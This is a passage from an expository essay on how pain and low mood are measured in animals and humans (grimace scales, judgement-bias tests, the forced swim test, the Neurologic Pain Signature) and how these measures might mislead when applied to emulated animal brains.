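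This result helps to interpret a puzzle from Mogil's field. *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)* found no evidence that mice with nerve injuries licked, lifted or shook the injured limb because of ongoing pain. The paper suggests that the mice may have had no spontaneous pain, that the researchers may have measured the wrong behaviours, or that such pain may have no visible signs in mice. King's result supports the second explanation, at least for rats with a similar injury, because the rats' choices revealed a pain that is hard to see in their ordinary behaviour.

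Animals can also treat their own pain. In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues gave broiler chickens, which often go lame because they grow so fast, a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that weren't lame, and the lamest ate the most. A reflex could not produce this behavior, because the bird has to connect the feed with feeling better some time later.

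Trade-offs are another way to find out how much something matters to an animal. Rats dislike bright light, so researchers put them in a lit chamber where they can reach a dark one only by crossing a floor of blunt spikes. Rats with a sore paw hesitate longer before crossing. The rats weigh the light against the spikes, much as the flies that cross an electrified surface for alcohol weigh the shocks against the alcohol. Making the light brighter or the spikes taller should change the rats' decision.

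Reward-and-punishment tests come closer to measuring suffering than reflex tests do, but they require more of the animal. *Deep Learning-based Animal Behavior Analysis* (2025) points out that a mouse's ability to learn affects its results on these tests. This is a problem for an emulation with fixed synapses.

### What the tests need from an emulation

The parts that an emulated mouse would need differ from test to test, and so do the faults that would mislead a monitor:

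| Test | Parts that must work | Fault that hides distress | Fault that gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paw withdrawal | Skin receptors, spinal cord, leg muscles | Weak signals to the leg | Overexcitable spinal cord |
| Grimace scale | Facial muscles, the brainstem cells that drive them, a normal waking state | No signal to the face | Eyelids that droop or muscles that stay tense |
| Place preference | Walking, telling places apart, learning from reward, memory, a modelled painkiller | Synapses that cannot change | A painkiller that acts directly on the reward system |
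| Self-dosing | All of these, plus hunger, taste and a delayed effect of the drug | No link between the feed and later relief | A liking for the taste of the drugged feed |
| Trade-off | Two motives of adjustable strength | One motive that always wins | A general reluctance to move |

The brainstem cells in the second row form the facial motor nucleus, a cluster on each side that controls the muscles of the eyelids, ears, nose and whiskers. A builder interested mainly in the cortex might easily leave it out.

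The grimace scale can't yet be used on simulated bodies either. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard University and Google DeepMind presented a virtual rat, a jointed body controlled by an artificial neural network. They trained the network to reproduce the movements of real rats, and its internal activity predicted activity in movement-related areas of the rats' brains better than measurements of the movements did. The body can walk, rear and groom, and could presumably limp or hunch its back. It can't make the facial expressions that the scale measures because it has no facial muscles to narrow an eye or pull back an ear.

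Posture might partly make up for this. The software in *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors*, a 2026 study, tracks 13 points on a mouse's face and also detects a hunched body and a lowered head, which a virtual rat could already show. However, Aldarondo's controller learned by imitation, so if the training footage had included rats protecting a sore paw, the virtual rat would protect a healthy one. Its posture could be evidence of pain only if an emulated brain controlled the body instead. The walk of Eon's fly is no evidence about its brain for the same reason.

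Giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, as Sandberg suggests, would work only if the model contains something for the drug to act on. To simulate morphine, builders would need to know which neurons carry opioid receptors and what happens when the drug binds to them, and a wiring map includes neither. Drugs such as carprofen are easier to simulate because they work largely by calming inflamed tissue, which a builder could imitate by turning down the injury signal from the virtual body. This would also avoid the side effects of real drugs. In Sturman and colleagues' experiments, mice that received an opioid as well as an anti-inflammatory lost more weight and moved about much more four hours after surgery, so activity would have been a misleading sign of recovery.

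The programmer still intervenes by turning down a signal, but this does not predetermine the result. The monitor learns whether the emulated brain will, on its own, make an extra effort to have the signal turned down.

### An emulated mouse with a flat face

Suppose builders simulate an inflamed ankle in an emulated mouse. In the living mouse they copied, the same inflammation raised the average grimace score from 0.2 to 1.0 (the numbers are invented). The emulated mouse's score stays at 0.2, which could happen for at least three reasons.

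An emulated mouse that scores 0 on the grimace scale after an injury may feel no pain, perhaps because the injury signal never gets beyond the spinal cord. It may be in pain but unable to control its face, because the facial motor nucleus is missing or disconnected. Or inhibition may be too strong throughout the model and weaken all of its output, so that every command to the muscles arrives at, say, a quarter of its proper strength. The scale has only three steps for each feature, so an ear that moves a quarter of the normal distance will probably score 0.

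Watching the mouse for longer will not separate these explanations. A damped mouse moves and eats little, but so does a mouse in pain. *Animal models of rheumatoid pain* describes reduced feeding and movement as recognised signs of pain, known as pain-suppressed behaviours. The monitor should therefore check the mouse's general output in a copy that has no injury, and test the face with something that does not hurt. The results to expect are:

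| Check | No pain | Pain, but no control of the face | Damped output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks at a puff of air | Yes | No | Weakly or not at all |
| Uninjured copy eats and explores normally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uninjured copy learns which chamber has food | Yes | Yes | Slowly or not at all |
| Injured copy prefers the chamber where the injury signal was turned down | No | Yes | Unclear |

The last check, whether the mouse prefers the chamber with relief, separates absent pain from absent facial control, but interpreting it requires the food test. If the mouse can learn where food is but shows no interest in relief, that is fairly good evidence that the inflammation does not bother it. If it can't learn where food is either, its lack of interest in relief is not evidence about pain. The blink tests the facial motor nucleus and the eyelid muscle, but it is a brainstem reflex and could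 still work if the route from the forebrain to the face were broken. A mouse in pain with that fault would blink and keep a flat face, but still prefer the chamber with relief.

If the output is damped, behaviour may never show whether the mouse is in pain. But the monitor can rerun the same ten seconds from a saved state, with and without the inflamed ankle, using the same random numbers each time. Any difference in the commands to the face must then come from the injury, even if it is far too small to see on the face. A difference would show that the injury signal reaches the facial motor nucleus, perhaps only through a reflex, but not that the mouse minds it. To find that out, the monitor would have to examine the cells that encode unpleasantness, or repair the damping and repeat the place test. It is safer to make the repair in the uninjured copy and add the inflammation only once the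 mouse can eat, learn and walk away.

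## The ambiguous-tone test and other measures of low mood

An emulated mouse that is in no pain could still be miserable for days. Low mood doesn't cause an obvious reaction like a flinch. It may make a mouse less active, but so does weak motor output. Researchers who study depression and animal welfare have therefore looked for low mood in the choices animals make, especially when an animal has to guess whether something good or bad is coming. Other tests measure whether an animal still seeks out sugar, or how soon it stops trying to escape.

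### The tone in between

Anxious and depressed people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl, of the University of Bristol, found a similar tendency, now called judgement bias, in rats. They taught each rat to press a lever for food when it heard one tone and to leave the lever alone when it heard another. If the rat pressed the lever after the second tone, it got 30 seconds of white noise about as loud as a vacuum cleaner.

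The researchers then made life unpredictable for some of the rats. Up to twice a day, at random times, they did something mildly unpleasant, such as tilting the cage, leaving the bedding damp or adding an unfamiliar rat. The other rats' housing did not change. After nine days the researchers began playing tones pitched between the two the rats knew. Presumably, a rat that pressed quickly was expecting food and one that held back was expecting noise.

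Rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press after the food tone and after the in-between tones closest to it. They also pressed less often, but that difference could have been due to chance. The two groups ate free food equally fast, were equally active and did equally well on the tones they had learned, so hunger, sluggishness and forgetting are unlikely explanations. The stressed rats expected the food less, but there was no sign that they expected the noise more. The experiment used only nine rats.

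### How large the effect is

Many laboratories have since run versions of the test. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined 557 results from 20 articles in which animals received drugs that raise or lower mood in people. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations in the expected direction, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.53, so the true effect could be zero. Results varied a great deal between drugs and between laboratories.

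Drugs that act on the noradrenaline system had the opposite of the expected effect. When Neville and colleagues left them out, the average rose to 0.40 and the interval no longer included zero. They had reason to exclude them, since both drugs can cause anxiety and depression as side effects. But they decided to do so after seeing the results, and one of the drugs, reboxetine, is an antidepressant, so the higher figure probably overstates how well the test works.

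In 2020, Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues published a companion analysis of treatments other than drugs, such as better or worse housing, and also found a small effect in the expected direction. The effect is small in people too. *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, a study of a human version of the task, points out that if the link with mood is weak even in people, who can say how they feel, researchers can conclude only so much from an animal's responses.

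An effect of this size is not much use for judging one animal. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and animals in low mood score on average 0.4 standard deviations worse than contented ones. If a monitor sets the alarm so that specificity is 90 per cent, sensitivity will be about 19 per cent, and about four in five animals in low mood will go unnoticed. The test works better for comparing groups.

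### Shaken bees and flies

Insects also show judgement bias. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues taught honeybees that one mixture of odours came with sugar and another with bitter quinine. They shook some of the bees for a minute to imitate a badger raiding the hive. The shaken bees were less likely than the others to extend their mouthparts for the quinine mixture and for the in-between mixture most like it. In 2018 a group that included Mendl and Paul reported a similar result in fruit flies, which had learned to approach one odour for sugar and avoid another that came with a shock. After shaking, the flies were less likely to approach odours in between the two.

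Either insects have something like moods, or an animal can show judgement bias without a mood. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* gives some support to the second possibility. Animals that have learned to tell a good stimulus from a bad one often respond most strongly to a stimulus slightly beyond the good one, on the side away from the bad. In the study, bees given a pleasant experience responded more to stimuli between the two, as an optimist would, but less to stimuli beyond the good one. Their whole response curve had shifted toward the bad stimulus. If the bees had only become more optimistic, they should have responded at least as much as other bees to the stimuli beyond the good one.

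This shift might still be one effect of a good mood in bees. But it could also happen in a simple learning circuit that feels nothing, and most experiments would miss the shift because they test only stimuli between the trained ones. A monitor should therefore play an emulation some tones outside the range it learned.

### Sugar and the loss of pleasure

Depressed people often stop enjoying things, a symptom known as anhedonia. The usual way to look for it in rodents is the sucrose preference test. The animal has two bottles, one of water and one of weak sugar solution, and the researcher works out

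preference = sugar solution drunk / total liquid drunk × 100

A rat that drinks 27 millilitres of sugar solution and 3 of water has a preference of 90 per cent. If that falls to 65 per cent after weeks of mild stress, researchers usually conclude that sugar has become less enjoyable. (These numbers are invented.)

The sugar test is cheap and needs no training, but its results have been hard to reproduce. Some laboratories find that rodents drink less sugar solution after weeks of mild stress, and others do not. Harding and her colleagues took their unpredictable housing from this line of research, and their stressed rats drank as much sugar solution as the others. Perhaps the housing was too mild to dull the pleasure of sugar, or the sugar test missed a change that the tone test detected. Body weight also confounds the results, since stressed animals may be smaller and drink less of everything.

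A more basic objection is that an animal could pass the test while depressed. Neville and colleagues cite research in which depressed people preferred sugar to water as much as anyone else did. An animal could also fail the test while still able to feel pleasure. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not go and get food, but they still lick their lips when a researcher puts sugar in their mouths.

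In an unfinished emulation, sugar drinking may not depend on mood. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, for example, the connections are fixed, so the fly would go on preferring sugar even if its mood changed.

### Learned helplessness

Another line of research began with dogs. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs in harnesses. One dog in each pair could stop the shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other received the same shocks but could not stop them. A day later the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to stop the shocks in the harness soon learned to jump, as did dogs that had received none. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks did not learn to jump, and many lay down and took the shocks.

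Since both dogs in a pair had received the same shocks, pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the second dog had learned that nothing it did mattered. They called this learned helplessness, and it became an influential model of depression.

In 2016 Maier and Seligman wrote that their original theory of learned helplessness was backwards. Decades of work, mostly on rats, had shown that passivity is a mammal's default response to prolonged harm. Long-lasting shock activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, and these neurons suppress attempts to escape. But an animal can learn that it has control over the shock. Part of the prefrontal cortex detects this control and quiets the serotonin neurons, so the animal keeps trying to escape.

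On the old theory, an emulation that could not learn could not become helpless, but on the new one it could become passive without learning anything. It might then stay passive, because learning normally ends the state. This could happen to a mouse emulation with a brainstem but no working prefrontal cortex. If the emulation lacked serotonin instead, the mouse might keep struggling however hopeless its situation was.

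An unfinished emulation may also actually be helpless. If the commands from its brain do not reach its virtual body, nothing it does affects what happens to it, as with the second dog in each pair. Builders could create these conditions unintentionally by connecting the senses before the muscles.

### The forced swim test

Roger Porsolt introduced the best-known test of "behavioural despair" in 1977. A researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water that it cannot climb out of and times how long it swims and how long it floats, usually over five or six minutes. Rodents swim for longer on antidepressants, so drug companies used the test to look for new ones. Many researchers went further and treated floating as a sign of depression.

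Few of the bodies that oversee animal research still defend that interpretation. The NC3Rs' *Position paper* (2024) accepts that the test detects existing types of antidepressant but calls its use as a model of depression "indefensible". A floating rodent keeps its nose above the water, so floating may simply save energy. *The invalidity of the forced swim test* (2026), a critical report by the animal-rights group PETA, describes an experiment in which rats had to swim until they sank, which took up to two hours. Those that had floated more in the first 15 minutes lasted longer.

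Rats may also float because they remember being in the water before. They usually float more on the second day, but rats given a drug that disrupts memory stayed more active. In another experiment, researchers gave rats a way out of the water on the first day, and the rats still floated more in later tests. If the floating were learned helplessness, the escape should have prevented it.

The main objection for emulations is that the test measures movement. Stimulants reduce floating by making animals more active, whether or not they improve mood. An emulated mouse with weak motor output would float almost at once and appear to be in despair, while one with runaway excitation would thrash for the full six minutes and look as if it had taken an antidepressant.

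Governments have begun to restrict the test, which no country's drug regulator requires. Britain stopped licensing it as a model of depression in March 2024, after the Animals in Science Committee's *Forced Swim Test Report* (2023). Three licences remain, down from nine, and all three expire by 2028, according to a Home Office minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025). The Home Office can still approve the test for screening antidepressants or studying the biology of stress. The UK Government's strategy *Replacing animals in science* (November 2025) promises support for alternatives to these uses but does not ban the uses themselves.

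According to PETA, New South Wales made the forced swim test illegal in 2024, and the code of conduct of AgResearch, a New Zealand institute that oversees animal work at more than 40 organisations, bars its ethics committees from considering it. The Pharmacy Council of India told the agencies under it in 2025, and again in January 2026, to review their use of the test. Even so, *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test* (Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used tests in depression research.

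### Running the tests on an emulation

The ambiguous-tone test is the most informative of these tests and also the most demanding. An emulated mouse would have to hear the difference between two tones, learn what each means, remember it for days, want the food and press the lever in time. Training takes so long even in living rats that Jones, Neville and colleagues automated the test (*Assessing animal affect*, 2018). It would take far longer in a slow emulation. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, nine days of unpredictable housing would take almost three years to run.

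Builders could avoid some of the training by teaching the mouse the tones before they scan its brain. An accurate copy would remember them, so mistakes would show that the memory had not survived. For now this is only an idea, because wiring maps do not record how strong each synapse is.

Suppose that an emulated mouse has learned the task, and that the higher tone means food. Let x be the pitch of a tone, from 0 for the noise tone to 1 for the food tone. In an invented but realistic example, the chance that a healthy mouse presses the lever, in per cent, is

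p(x) = 5 + 90 / (1 + e^(−12(x − 0.5)))

The 0.5 is the pitch at which the mouse is equally likely to press or hold back, and the 12 sets how sharply it tells the tones apart. Low mood would make the mouse demand better evidence before it pressed, so suppose that 0.5 becomes 0.6. Poor hearing would blur the tones, so 12 becomes 4. With a weak reward signal the mouse would care less about the food. It would need better evidence and would also press less often when it was sure, so 0.5 becomes 0.6 and 90 becomes 60. If the mouse moved slowly, four presses in ten might come after the time limit, which would cut every figure by 40 per cent. The results are:

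| State of the mouse | Noise tone | Near noise | Middle | Near food | Food tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 95% |
| Low mood | 5% | 6% | 26% | 82% | 94% |
| Poor tone discrimination | 16% | 29% | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| Weak reward signal | 5% | 6% | 19% | 56% | 65% |
| Slow movement | 3% | 6% | 30% | 54% | 57% |

Low mood and the three faults all reduce pressing after the near-food tone, but the faults reduce it more. A monitor who played only that tone would think the mouse with poor hearing was more miserable than the mouse in low mood. Poor hearing is a realistic fault, since the overactive Kenyon cells in Minnick and colleagues' first model would have made odours similarly hard to tell apart.

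The tones at either end help to separate the explanations. In low mood the mouse still answers them almost normally, whereas each of the faults changes its response to the food tone. But one more fault produces exactly the same figures as low mood. If an error in the simulated ear made every tone sound lower by a tenth of the gap between the two known tones, the mouse would hold back more in the middle and still do well at the ends. The monitor therefore needs some further checks:

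| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tone discrimination | Play only the two known tones | More mistakes on both |
| Error in pitch | Train another copy with the lower tone meaning food | That copy looks optimistic |
| Weak reward signal | Offer food freely, then make the mouse work for it | It eats slowly or gives up early |
| Slow movement | Allow more time, or use one lever for each answer | The bias disappears |

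If the mouse passes all of these checks, low mood becomes a more likely explanation, but only because the monitor has ruled out some others. For example, the mouse might still have learned too much from punishment and too little from reward, and so expect the worst without feeling bad. Neville and colleagues have the same reservation about their own results. The drugs changed the animals' choices roughly as expected, but this does not prove that they did so by changing how the animals felt.

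A weak reward signal may be a welfare problem even when it comes from a fault in the emulation. A mouse that no longer cares about food may have anhedonia, and this is just as bad for the mouse whether the cause is stress or a wrong number in the code. Builders can therefore use the reward check to find what to repair, but not to establish that the mouse is all right.

### Two copies of the same mouse

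Living animals differ so much from one another that experiments on mood need large groups. In *Cognitive Judgment Bias Interacts with Risk Based Decision Making*, researchers gave 30 male rats ten ambiguous-tone tests each. Averaged over the ten tests, 20 rats were pessimistic and 10 were optimistic. If chance puts more of the pessimists in one cage, its conditions will seem worse for the rats than they are. An experiment needs about 100 animals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and few laboratories use that many.

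Software avoids this problem because builders can save an emulated mouse once it has learned the tones, start two copies from that state, and keep one in a comfortable virtual cage and the other in a bare box. The copies have the same genes, upbringing, temperament and training, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Seligman and Maier similarly gave two dogs identical shocks and varied only whether the dog could stop them, but their dogs could still differ in genes, upbringing and temperament.

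Researchers usually give no food after an ambiguous tone, so living animals may gradually learn that pressing in response earns nothing, which looks like growing pessimism. The builders can avoid this problem by returning a copy to its saved state after every tone, so that each ambiguous tone is the first it has heard.

One pair of copies is not enough, however. Small disturbances can grow in a brain, so two copies might behave differently just because a whisker touched a wall a moment sooner in one run. The builders should run each condition many times with different random numbers and compare the averages. Even a hundred runs are evidence about only one mouse, and another mouse might find the bare box restful.

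The more serious weakness is that the design cannot reveal a fault that all the copies have. Suppose both copies press after the middle tone 26 per cent of the time. The monitor finds no difference and concludes, perhaps correctly, that the bare box does no harm. But if the original mouse pressed 50 per cent of the time before its brain was scanned, something may have made both copies miserable. A severe fault could also hide the effect of the box, because a mouse that almost never presses can hardly press less in worse conditions.

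The builders must therefore record the original animal's answers before the scan. They can also test a suspected fault by repairing it in one copy and leaving it in the other. If the repaired copy becomes more optimistic and still passes the checks on hearing, reward and movement, the fault was probably lowering the other copy's mood, or at least its expectations. This method works only for faults that somebody already suspects.

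Running many copies may also cause more suffering, as using more animals can in a laboratory. If the bare box does make the mouse miserable, 50 runs in it may mean 50 miserable mice. Helplessness tests are worse because they inflict the harm they measure. To find out whether an emulation gives up after inescapable shocks, someone has to shock it, and if it can suffer, the experiment will make it suffer. The same is true of putting it in virtual water to see how long it struggles.

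The ambiguous-tone test is easier to make harmless. The experimenter can replace the tone that signals noise with one that signals a smaller reward, as researchers did in three of the 20 articles that Neville and colleagues reviewed. Effects in those studies were at least as large as in the studies that used punishment. The builders also don't have to create a bad condition for the comparison. They can compare the latest version of the emulation with the previous one while keeping both in a comfortable cage.

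## The Neurologic Pain Signature

An emulated animal in pain may be unable to show it, so it would be useful to detect pain from brain activity alone. The best-tested way to attempt this in humans is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), a formula that turns a brain scan into one number that should rise with pain. The NPS is a neural signature, a pattern of brain activity from which researchers infer a mental state. Researchers calibrated it against healthy adults' reports of what they felt, which mice cannot give.

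### How a scan becomes a score

Wager, Atlas and colleagues built the signature using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013). fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting the changes in blood oxygen that follow it by a few seconds. The scanner records these changes in small cubes of brain called voxels, which each contain thousands of neurons.

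In the first study, 20 people lay in the scanner while a device heated the left forearm for ten seconds at a time. The researchers set four temperatures for each person, from a harmless warmth of about 41°C to a strong pain at about 47°C, and the person rated each trial on a nine-point scale. The researchers restricted the analysis to brain areas that stood out in earlier pain studies. They then used a form of regression to give each voxel a weight, so that the weighted activity predicted the ratings. The score for a new scan is

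NPS score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the change in activity in voxel i during the event, and wᵢ is the weight of that voxel. Most weights are positive in regions such as the insula, the thalamus and the anterior cingulate cortex, so increased activity there usually raises the score. In some other regions, including part of the occipital cortex at the back of the brain, most weights are negative, so increased activity there usually lowers it.

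To test the method, the researchers calculated the weights from 19 people, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this until they had predicted everyone's ratings. The predictions were off by about one point on average.

### Results in four groups of people

Wager and colleagues then applied the same weights to three new groups:

| Study | People | Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
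|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Painful heat and harmless warmth | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 33 | The same, on a different scanner | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 40 | Painful heat and harmless warmth | 85% | 78% |
| 3 | 40 | Painful heat and a photograph of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% |
| 4 | 21 | Painful heat and warmth, before an opioid | 90% | 81% |

(For the last row, the text of the paper gives 95 and 62 per cent instead.)

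In the first two studies, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors in the data they were classifying. This threshold was 1.40 in the first study and 1.32 in the second, which used a scanner with a stronger magnet. They kept 1.40 for the other rows, and accuracy fell. Fewer trials per person may explain part of the fall, but the lower figures are more realistic because a monitor would also have to use a threshold fixed in advance.

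The people in the third study had recently gone through a break-up and still felt rejected. When they looked at the ex-partner, 27 per cent scored above the pain threshold, compared with 12 per cent when they looked at a friend, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did better when they compared two scans of the same person, one with heat and one with the ex-partner, and guessed that the higher score was the painful one, which was right 95 per cent of the time. But this forced choice requires knowing in advance that one of the two scans involves pain.

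In the fourth study, participants received remifentanil, a strong opioid. At its peak, the drug cut the response to painful heat by 53 per cent, whether or not participants knew they were getting it.

Most of the unhappy people in the rejection study scored below the threshold, so the signature is useful for detecting pain specifically, but a distress monitor that relied on it would miss most of them. *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (Chang, Gianaros and colleagues, 2015) describes a separate signature for the emotion that unpleasant pictures cause. That signature distinguished strong from weak emotion with 93.5 per cent accuracy and did not respond to physical pain. A distress monitor would therefore need several signatures, and no complete set exists.

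### Reverse inference

These studies start with pain and look for the activity that accompanies it, whereas a monitor has to start with the activity and work back to pain. In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined this kind of reasoning, known as reverse inference. It is a fallacy if treated as proof, since the same activity may have other causes. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

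P(pain | activity) = P(activity | pain) × P(pain) / [P(activity | pain) × P(pain) + P(activity | no pain) × P(no pain)]

The activity is strong evidence of pain only if it is rare when there is no pain. Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region linked to language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 19 per cent of those involving language and 8.5 per cent of the others. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a task involved language should therefore raise that only to 69 per cent on seeing the region active.

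The same calculation works for the NPS. In the first study, a score above the threshold was 19 times as likely during painful heat as during warmth. In the third, it was only about three times as likely during painful heat as during rejection. Suppose again that 2 per cent of runs involve distress, always in the form of pain. If the other runs resemble warmth, 28 per cent of alarms are real. If they resemble rejection, 6 per cent are. The value of an alarm therefore depends on which other states the subject might be in, and nobody has a list of the states that a malfunctioning brain can enter.

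### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain because a mutation disables a sodium channel, Nav1.7, in the nerves that carry injury signals. Their sense of touch is normal. *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals* (Salomons et al., 2016) scanned two such people and four controls while pricking the back of the hand 24 times. Both groups rated the sensation as about equally intense. Only the controls called it painful, but the "pain matrix", the set of regions that respond when people are in pain, was active in all six.

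In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Wager objected that the researchers had not isolated the activity that increased with pain in the controls, so they had nothing to compare the two pain-free patients with. He accepted that the regions may not be specific to pain, but argued that certain patterns of activity within them are. His 2013 data give this some support. Heat and rejection activate some of the same regions, but the pattern of activity within a single one of these regions could still distinguish the two fairly well. Salomons and colleagues compared overall activity in regions and did not calculate the NPS. With only two patients, they could also have missed a real difference.

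The experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring pain from which brain regions are active, but much weaker evidence against the signature. If an emulation's insula becomes active after a pinprick, a monitor should conclude very little from this about whether the emulation is in pain.

The NPS could also miss pain that is present. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Judging by self-report, facial expression, voice and withdrawal, this person still felt pain, at times excessively. Several of the signature's important weights are in the damaged regions, so the NPS might well have given a low score. Salomons told Scientific American that ruling out pain was the most dangerous use of brain imaging. Wager and colleagues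 warn that a signature cannot rule out pain with an unusual neural basis, and any pain in an emulation that lacks part of its insula would have such a basis.

### Salience, breathlessness and finger tapping

A stimulus is salient if it seizes attention, as burning heat does. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (Mouraux and Iannetti, 2018) argues that much of what researchers take for pain activity is a response to salience. Sudden sounds, touches and flashes that are salient enough produce largely the same scans as painful stimuli. The NPS studies compared burning heat with mild warmth, which is much less salient, and with photographs, which do not touch the body. The signature might therefore detect any salient bodily event, whether or not it hurts.

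A single neuron illustrates the danger of testing too few stimuli. It fired when the face was painfully hot and did not respond to ordinary touch, so an experimenter who tested only those two stimuli would have called it a pain neuron. But it also fired vigorously when an object approached the face, especially a new or threatening one.

Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, including Wager, gave the NPS a harder test in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness* (2021). They had people breathe in against a resistance, which is unpleasant and somewhat frightening but not painful. The NPS score rose during the breathlessness, while people waited for it, and even when they tapped their fingers against their thumb. The study included no painful stimulus for comparison, so the scores may have stayed well below what pain would produce. Still, a score above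 zero is clearly not enough to show pain. A false alarm for breathlessness would be useful in a distress monitor, since something unpleasant is happening, but one for finger tapping would be a mistake.

One part of the signature, the pattern in the dorsal posterior insula, did not rise in any of these conditions. This small area receives injury signals, and Harrison and colleagues suggest requiring activity there as an additional criterion. Mouraux and Iannetti would probably be wary, because electrodes inside the human insula have recorded similar responses there to painful stimuli and equally salient painless ones. But the same recordings contained fast "gamma" oscillations that appeared with painful heat and not with the other stimuli. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (2019) reports that a neighbouring region responds preferentially to pain.

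Salience is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Activity that is more selective for pain seems to exist, perhaps at a scale too fine for fMRI. This is one reason to look for signatures in individual cells, which we could observe in an emulation.

### Placebos and the limits of the score

A placebo can lower the pain people report from the same heat, whether or not it changes what they feel. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and colleagues, 2018) combined individual data from 603 participants in 20 studies. Placebos moderately reduced reported pain but barely changed the NPS score. The score fell by 0.07 standard deviations in the studies with a low risk of bias, and by 0.22 among people whose pain the placebo had relieved.

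*Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (2024) describes a larger experiment that confirmed this. The 392 participants reported clearly less pain, but their NPS responses did not fall. Their responses in a second signature, SIIPS1 (the "stimulus intensity independent pain signature"), did fall. Researchers had trained SIIPS1 to predict the variation in pain ratings that the stimulus and the NPS leave unexplained. It reflects things like expectation and perceived control.

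Wager and his colleagues interpret the placebo results as evidence that the NPS measures pain arising from nociception and that placebos act on later stages of pain processing. This interpretation is reasonable, but it limits what the score can show. If the participants really suffered less, the NPS did not detect it. An emulation could suffer more than its original because it expects the worst or feels it has no control, and the NPS might not detect that either.

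*Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (2017) reports that the two signatures together explained about 26 per cent of the variation in single pain ratings, and 89 per cent after the researchers averaged 25 trials. Running 25 painful trials on an emulation would inflict a lot of pain to get an accurate score. Some of the noise that averaging removes comes from the scanner, though, and a simulated scan would not have it.

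Recent studies disagree about how well brain activity explains why some people feel more pain than others. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used six fMRI datasets with 1,046 people in all and found that brain responses to painful stimuli were related to how sensitive a person was to pain. Iannetti, a critic of the pain matrix, is a co-author. *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, 2026) used electrical activity recorded from the scalp instead. The pattern that explained why some of the 161 participants felt more pain than others held up when the same people were retested a month later, but failed in a separate group of 111. The pattern that tracked changes within one person held up in both tests, although it explained only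 about 8 per cent of the variation from one trial to the next. A monitor can therefore track changes within one emulation more reliably than it can compare that emulation with other people.

*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that existing pain signatures could not predict how strongly people's faces showed pain. An emulation could therefore have a high NPS response and a calm face without either measurement being wrong.

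### Carrying the signature to newborns

The closest precedent for using a signature on an emulation is a study of babies, who cannot report pain and whose brains differ from those used to fit the signature's weights. Earlier, *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) compared brain regions and found that 18 of the 20 regions that respond to pain in adults were also active in infants. A press release concluded that newborns feel pain as adults do. Mouraux and Iannetti criticise this conclusion as a clear case of reverse inference.

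*Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020) tried adult signatures instead. The researchers pricked the left foot of ten adults and 37 healthy babies, most of them a few days old, while scanning their brains. The babies received only the two weakest forces, which the adults found at most mildly painful and which do not visibly upset babies. The researchers then fitted the weights from the adult signatures onto a template of the infant brain.

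They judged success in two ways. The first was cosine similarity, which measures how closely the direction of the activity pattern matches the weights:

cosine similarity = Σ wᵢaᵢ / (√Σwᵢ² × √Σaᵢ²)

It runs from −1 for an inverted pattern to 1 for a perfect match. The second was whether the match improved as the force increased.

The NPS transferred to babies at least in part. At the stronger force, similarity to the NPS was above zero in both groups of babies, and about as high as in adults given the same pricks. But it was tiny in everyone, below 0.03. It was higher for the stronger force than for the weaker, but not significantly so in either group. The increase was significant only when the researchers pooled the groups and looked just at regions with positive weights. In regions with negative weights, activity falls in adults who are in pain, but it rose in the babies.

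SIIPS1 did not transfer to newborns. Duff and colleagues suggest that newborns do not yet have the expectations and sense of context that it reflects. The scans cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that an immature brain handles the same processes in a different pattern of activity.

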